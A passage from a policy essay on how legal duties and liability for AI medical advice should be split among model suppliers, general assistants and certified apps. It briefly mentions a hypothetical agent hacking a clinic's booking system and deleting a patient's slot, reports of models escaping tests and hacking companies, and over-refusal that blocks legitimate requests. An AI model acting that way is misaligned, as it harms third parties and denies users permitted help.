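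The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the court agrees, the buyer can go on running the chatbots, while families with older claims will have to seek compensation from what remains of the seller. The attorneys general of 40 states and the District of Columbia objected to the rules for the sale, and the guardian of a child filed a statement. In October the judge indicated that he would overrule the objections (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*), but the company dropped a clause that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. The hearing on the sale itself was due on 7 and 8 December.

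Character.AI shows that a company with millions of users can run out of money while injury claims are pending. The case is weaker evidence that the asymmetry caused this. The company sold entertainment, not certified medical advice, and it had its own AI models, so duties passed down by a supplier did not cause its failure.

Smaller firms that do depend on a supplier are probably in a worse position. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, identifies businesses that rely on AI infrastructure they do not own as one of two groups vulnerable to bankruptcy. Yara had raised less than $1 million in total, so it could not have covered the $1.5 million award in the example above from its funding. Insurance could cover the difference, but since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. A small firm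 therefore has to check whether its policy still covers its main product.

The families' best hope may be a claim against the supplier, as Google's part in the settlement with Sewell Setzer's mother suggests. A wealthy supplier does not go bankrupt along with its customer, and the customer's bankruptcy normally does not stop lawsuits against the supplier.

### Scoring the companies on the six marks

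The table applies the six marks of accountability to the chest-pain example in the EU to show who is easier to hold to account, and for what. This assumes that the rules for high-risk medical devices are in force and that the general assistant is neither a medical device nor high-risk.

| Mark | Maker of the certified application | Company behind the general assistant | Supplier of the application's model |
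|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test for the task | Yes | No | No |
| Licence or registration | Yes | Not for medical advice | Notice to the Commission, for the most capable models |
| Records | Files and logs | None required of its medical answers | Technical file on the model |
| Regulator with power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liability for harm | Yes | Probably, but untested | Only if the model itself is defective |
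| Money to pay | Often little | Usually plenty | Usually plenty |

The certified application's maker is more accountable than the general assistant's vendor in every respect except its ability to pay damages. If a patient moves from the certified product to a general assistant, she loses the testing, registration and records that might have prevented or explained a wrong answer. If she is harmed, her family can sue a company that can pay, but may find it harder to prove liability. Coder describes vendors of general models as "often protected" because they do not market them as clinical tools. Current suits against OpenAI, including one by the parents of a sixteen-year-old who killed himself, will test that view.

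The asymmetry along the chain leaves the patient with the tested product, but when that product fails, the company least able to pay bears the cost. Here the less accountable party is the poorer one, whereas when someone switches to an assistant, it is the less tested one.

Model providers are also few and easy to find, advantages that the table does not show. One regulator can therefore question several at once, as the FTC did with its October subpoenas. The Hong Kong company behind the AI Doctor would do badly on all six marks, although it sold a specialised medical product that should have carried the full duties. Against a firm like that, the most effective enforcer may be a supplier that monitors its customers and can cut off their access to its model. The supplier can do neither if the firm downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own computers.

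## Should general-purpose models carry the same duties, and under what rule?

The maker of a certified application has to test it but may be unable to pay for a mistake, while the richer company behind a general assistant does not have to test its medical answers. One remedy could be to put more duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. Opponents want the law to regulate uses instead, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Supporters answer that some faults start in the model and only its developer can fix them.

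### The case for regulating uses

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening harmful links. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline, and the harm lies in the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They would put most defences outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming mail.

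A limit on a tool with many lawful uses can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones, even when it is fairly accurate. In an invented example, one email request in 10,000 is for phishing, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly refuses 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, the filter stops 90 phishing emails and refuses about 10,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 110 for each phishing email it stops.

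The deployer also knows more about the setting than the model's developer does. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses an AI diagnostic tool. The hospital can foresee that its doctors may rely on the tool too much, and it can check the tool on its own patients. The developer could not do that for every hospital.

These arguments are weaker when a model gives a wrong answer about chest pain. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and explicitly exclude cases where people rely too heavily on flawed models for medical or legal advice. In those cases, they think it makes sense to study the model. Their essay gives a good reason to test a finished product in the setting where people use it, but it doesn't justify exempting a general assistant from that test.

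O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

### The case for duties on the model

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, announced a brief against leaving general-purpose AI out of the AI Act, signed by more than 50 people and organisations. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Kak, Myers West and colleagues (2023) argued that models carry faults such as bias into every product built on them, and that the makers of those products cannot effectively remove these faults.

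A model trained on text that describes heart attacks mainly as men experience them may underrate nausea and back pain in women. If 200 symptom-checking applications run on that model, each of the 200 firms has to discover the fault and write instructions to work around it. The supplier could fix it once for all 200 applications and for its own assistant. Kak and colleagues overstate their point a little, because an application's maker can often work around a fault it knows about. But the maker is less likely than the supplier to find the fault, since downstream firms usually cannot examine the training data or the gaps in the developer's evaluations.

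Kak and colleagues also worried about incentives. The governments' negotiating text at the time would have exempted a developer that excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Kak and colleagues compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which rarely inform anybody, and predicted that large developers would profit from applications while smaller firms took the blame.

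Defenders of use-based rules can reply that fixing a general model changes every product built on it. If the supplier makes its model advise more people to go to hospital, an application that was well balanced may now send too many, and its maker has to test it again. Kak and colleagues also concede that it is hard to ensure that a general model works for all possible uses. Supporters of upstream duties could answer that a developer need only test uses in which many people rely on the answer and a mistake is serious.

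The two sides disagree less about general assistants than about the models beneath them, because even someone who wants to regulate only uses can accept a duty to test what an assistant tells people about chest pain.

### How agents change both arguments

The argument so far assumes that a person reads an answer and decides what to do. But an AI agent takes steps itself to reach a goal. A woman with a tight chest might ask an agent to deal with it, and the agent might book her a cardiologist appointment three weeks away and clear her diary so she can rest.

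Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the user of an agent chooses the goal but the agent chooses the means. This weakens the argument from the deployer's knowledge. A clinic that offers an agent knows its patients, but it may not foresee that the agent will treat chest pain as a scheduling problem. Agents also weaken the phishing example, because one agent can carry out the whole fraud by writing the email, building the page behind the link and sending the message, although a careful criminal could divide the work among several agents.

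*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment that gives each side some support. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts when employees asked for them, and lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

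The agent's success in one office was a poor predictor of its success in the next, which is a reason to test each use. But people in both offices could exploit its decisions, and a weakness that appears wherever the system is used is a reason to work on the model. Current models would probably run the machine better, so the difference between the two offices is more informative than the losses.

Agents also fit the AI Act badly. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, another CERRE paper, 2025) add that one agent may move in and out of high-risk uses from task to task. The Act's accuracy requirement also suggests that each task has a known right answer, but an agent's tasks often don't. Meyers and colleagues expect monitoring and incident reports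 after release to become particularly important, because many of an agent's risks may appear only in use.

Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user, such as the clinic, primarily responsible. They would also hold developers and integrators responsible according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft funded the research, but because it sells both models and products built on them, it is hard to tell which allocation of responsibility would suit it.

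### Four principles for dividing the duties

Teichmann proposes that a company's duties should grow with its control over the AI, its ability to foresee harm, the benefit it gets, and its ability to prevent harm. The table applies these four principles to the chest-pain question.

| Principle | Maker of the symptom application | Company behind the general assistant | Supplier of the application's model |
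|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Instructions, guidelines and interface | The model and the whole product | The model and its updates |
| Foreseeability | Knows that patients will ask about chest pain | Knows that many users ask about their health | Can foresee medical errors in general, but not this product's |
| Benefit | Income from the application | Income from the assistant | Fees for access |
| Capability | Can test the finished product but not retrain the model | Can test the product and retrain the model | Can retrain the model but not test every product |

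For the general assistant, all four principles assign responsibility to the same company. Teichmann says the AI Act bases its allocation of duties on these principles, yet the Act does not require that company to test the assistant's medical answers. He explains that a model is not high-risk until someone deploys it in a high-risk field. That is a good reason to exempt a model on its own, but a general assistant is already deployed, and millions of people ask it about their health.

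Under these principles, the application's maker should test the finished product, and the model's supplier should repair the model and pass on what it knows. The principles can conflict when a start-up fine-tunes a model, because the start-up controls the change but may lack the means to find every new fault. Teichmann would let such a firm document the limits, test its narrower use and leave basic improvements to the original developer.

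### Five possible rules

Lawmakers could change the allocation in at least five ways, and could combine them. The table lists what each rule would change for the chest-pain question.

| Rule | Maker of the symptom application | Company behind the general assistant | Supplier of the application's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infer purpose from presentation and use | No change | Must test and document medical answers | No change |
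| 2. Attach duties to the function | Keeps its duties | Must test medical answers once enough people ask | No change |
| 3. Share information after sale | Must report faults to its supplier | Little change | Must warn customers and help with repairs |
| 4. Share liability | Can recover money from its supplier | Easier to sue | Pays for harm its model caused |
| 5. Lighten the specialised product's burden | Fewer or cheaper duties | No change | No change |

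### Rule 1: infer purpose from presentation and actual use

The European Commission's draft guidelines already infer a purpose from broad marketing, and the FDA may consider what a company knows about how people use its product. A stricter rule would treat any common use as an intended one. This would give general-purpose systems the intended purposes that the AI Act relies on. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compare regulating these systems under the Act to fitting "a square peg into a round hole" because of that reliance.

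The rule would be easy to apply to questions about chest pain. OpenAI publishes figures on how many people ask ChatGPT about their health, so it could hardly deny that this use is common.

The main drawback is that assistants have so many uses. People also ask them about wills, taxes and pensions, and the company might need a separate set of tests for each. Small firms could be worse off. If users of a recipe chatbot began to ask about allergic reactions, its maker could be selling a medical device without having changed the product.

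Because the rule depends on what a company knows, a company could evade it by not measuring what people ask. Regulators could use surveys or inspect samples of conversations, with some loss of privacy. Excluding medical use in the terms of service would no longer help the company unless the assistant also declined medical questions.

### Rule 2: attach duties to the function, perhaps above a number of users

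Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient supports something close to this, asking for oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Any company whose product tells people whether to see a doctor about chest pain would have to test that function, perhaps with the "competency" tests the FDA is considering.

A threshold would exempt the recipe chatbot. Meyers and colleagues suggest that the number of users could be a better sign of systemic risk than training computation, because risk grows with the number of people exposed and user counts are harder to manipulate. Their reasoning also applies to medical advice, though they were not writing about it. Suppose a proper test costs $3 million (another invented figure). That would come to $150 per user for an application with 20,000 users, and 10 cents per user for an assistant that 30 million people ask about their symptoms.

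The threshold should not apply to specialised applications. If it did, 500 untested applications with 20,000 users each could together serve 10 million people. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the threshold only to products not sold for medical use.

Meyers and colleagues oppose broadly extending the high-risk list, which in the extreme would put most AI systems under the heaviest duties. They want the AI Office to develop the Act's neglected category of general-purpose AI systems, but only after seeing how well contracts, market incentives and existing duties limit the risks. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell access to general-purpose models, gave support or input to the project.

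Waiting to regulate is reasonable for new uses whose dangers nobody understands yet. It is harder to justify for advice about symptoms, because market incentives depend on customers recognising a bad product, and a patient wrongly told to rest usually cannot tell that the advice is wrong until it is too late.

A company could try to evade the rule by labelling its answers as general information or by dividing its users among several brands. It could also make the assistant refuse all questions about symptoms, which would satisfy the rule but leave some people without advice that might have sent them to hospital.

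### Rule 3: make suppliers share information and cooperate after sale

Meyers and colleagues propose "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law should not favour one way of dividing work among companies unless a more important goal, such as accountability, justifies it. They accept that one company should have the main responsibility before a product goes on sale, because this prevents duplicated checks. After that, they say, every company in the chain should make sure the others have the information they need to meet their duties and deal with incidents.

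This would fill a gap in the AI Act. If a model falls below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act does not require its provider and the firms that build on it to tell each other about serious incidents. Suppose the maker of the symptom application found that the model misses heart attacks when patients mention jaw pain. Under this rule, it would tell the model's provider, which would warn the other 199 firms in the earlier example and help them deal with the fault.

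The rule would also cover the cloud platforms through which many firms get models. The Act barely addresses these platforms, although Microsoft's catalogue alone hosts more than 1,700 models.

Sharing information costs less than certifying a model for medical use, but it creates other problems. A supplier may compete with its customers, so both have trade secrets to protect. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, and a public warning about a weakness can help attackers. Meyers and colleagues suggest a shared database of incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity, with rules on disclosure.

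Teichmann would add recommended contract clauses that require suppliers to tell customers about newly discovered risks and help fix them. He also wants providers of systemic-risk models to keep track of significant products built on their models, so they can send warnings quickly, as manufacturers do in a product recall. Tracking would make it harder for a supplier to say it did not know its model was giving medical advice.

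A supplier could still send late or vague warnings. Meyers and colleagues say the Act's monitoring provisions do not specify what happens to a company that fails to give others the information they need, and they want a way to resolve such disputes. A company that publishes its model's weights may not know whom to warn. The rule would also do little for someone who asks a general assistant, because the company that runs the assistant also runs the model and already has the information.

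### Rule 4: share liability, with a right to recover from the supplier

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person can sue the maker of a defective component, but the component maker can use its contract to pass the cost back to the company that built the application. A stronger rule would let that company recover the component maker's share of the cost, whatever the contract says.

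In the earlier example of a $1.5 million award, the contract capped what the maker could recover from its supplier at a year's fees, or $24,000. Under this rule, if a court found the model 60% responsible, the maker could recover $900,000.

The right to recover belongs to the maker, so if the maker goes bankrupt, its other creditors may share the $900,000. The family therefore also needs a direct claim against the supplier. If the supplier owed only its own share and the maker had $200,000, the family would receive at most $1.1 million. If the supplier owed the whole award and had to pursue the maker for the rest, the family would receive all of it.

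The supplier would pass on part of the cost. If one medical application in 50 led to a claim of this size each year, the supplier would expect to pay $18,000 a year per application, three-quarters of the fees it collects from each one. It might raise its prices for medical customers or forbid medical use altogether. A ban would also be the easiest way to evade the rule, unless it gave no protection to a supplier that knew the use continued.

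### The liability clause in the draft SAFE AI Act

Several proposals in the US Congress would put duties on model developers, but most target catastrophes. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require large frontier developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and accept outside audits, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a federal draft circulating that month as not directly covering most deployers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a bill drafted by Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Wrong answers about chest pain would be unlikely to count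 as harm of this kind, as under California's SB 53.

Two other drafts deal with liability. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined in November, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the bill's liability rules ambitious. The bill, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

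The SAFE AI Act's liability clause would probably not help the person with chest pain, because she asked the question herself and so is hard to describe as a third party, at least when she uses a general assistant. Calling a wrong answer an "action" against her is also a stretch. The clause fits agents much better. If she sent an agent to find her an urgent appointment and it broke into a clinic's booking system and deleted another patient's slot, that patient would be a third party. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs explained the need for the bill by pointing to models that had escaped from tests and hacked other companies.

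A clause covering advice would have to mention advice explicitly. For example, lawmakers could make a developer liable when its model gives dangerous health advice and the developer had not tested it for that purpose. Such a clause would apply directly to the assistant's company, and to the supplier of an application's model if the fault lay in the model.

State law will matter in the meantime. The SAFE AI Act would set a minimum and let states adopt stronger protections. By contrast, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI firms but override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a bill could give patients a new basis for claims while overriding state chatbot laws that already let some injured people sue.

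### Rule 5: lighten the specialised product's burden

Lawmakers could also narrow the gap by asking less of specialised firms, as Colorado did when it replaced its 2024 act. Innolitics wants the FDA to ask less of medical device makers before sale. Teichmann supports simpler procedures if they remove unnecessary work but keep the AI Act's requirements on transparency and risk management. Meyers and colleagues would start by easing the duty to sign an agreement with every supplier, which raises costs even when a component has little effect on compliance.

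Lighter rules could make patients safer if they kept enough patients from switching to untested products. In the earlier invented example, total harm was 2.5 per 1,000 users if half of them switched to an assistant that caused 4. If lighter rules raised the application's harm to 1.5 but only 20% of users switched, the total would fall to 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.0. But if the application's harm rose to 2.5, lighter rules could not reduce the total even if nobody switched.

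Governments could cut the cost of testing without lowering the standard. A regulator could maintain one large set of chest-pain cases and let every maker test its product on them, instead of leaving each firm to collect its own. The regulator would have to keep the cases secret, because a model trained on them could pass without doing well on new ones. Taxpayers would bear some of the cost. Makers of general assistants could use the same test.

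This rule places no new duty on a model supplier or an assistant's company, so it would do nothing for the many people who already ask assistants about their symptoms. A large company could also sell its medical product through a small subsidiary to qualify for lighter treatment, so any size limit would have to count the whole corporate group.
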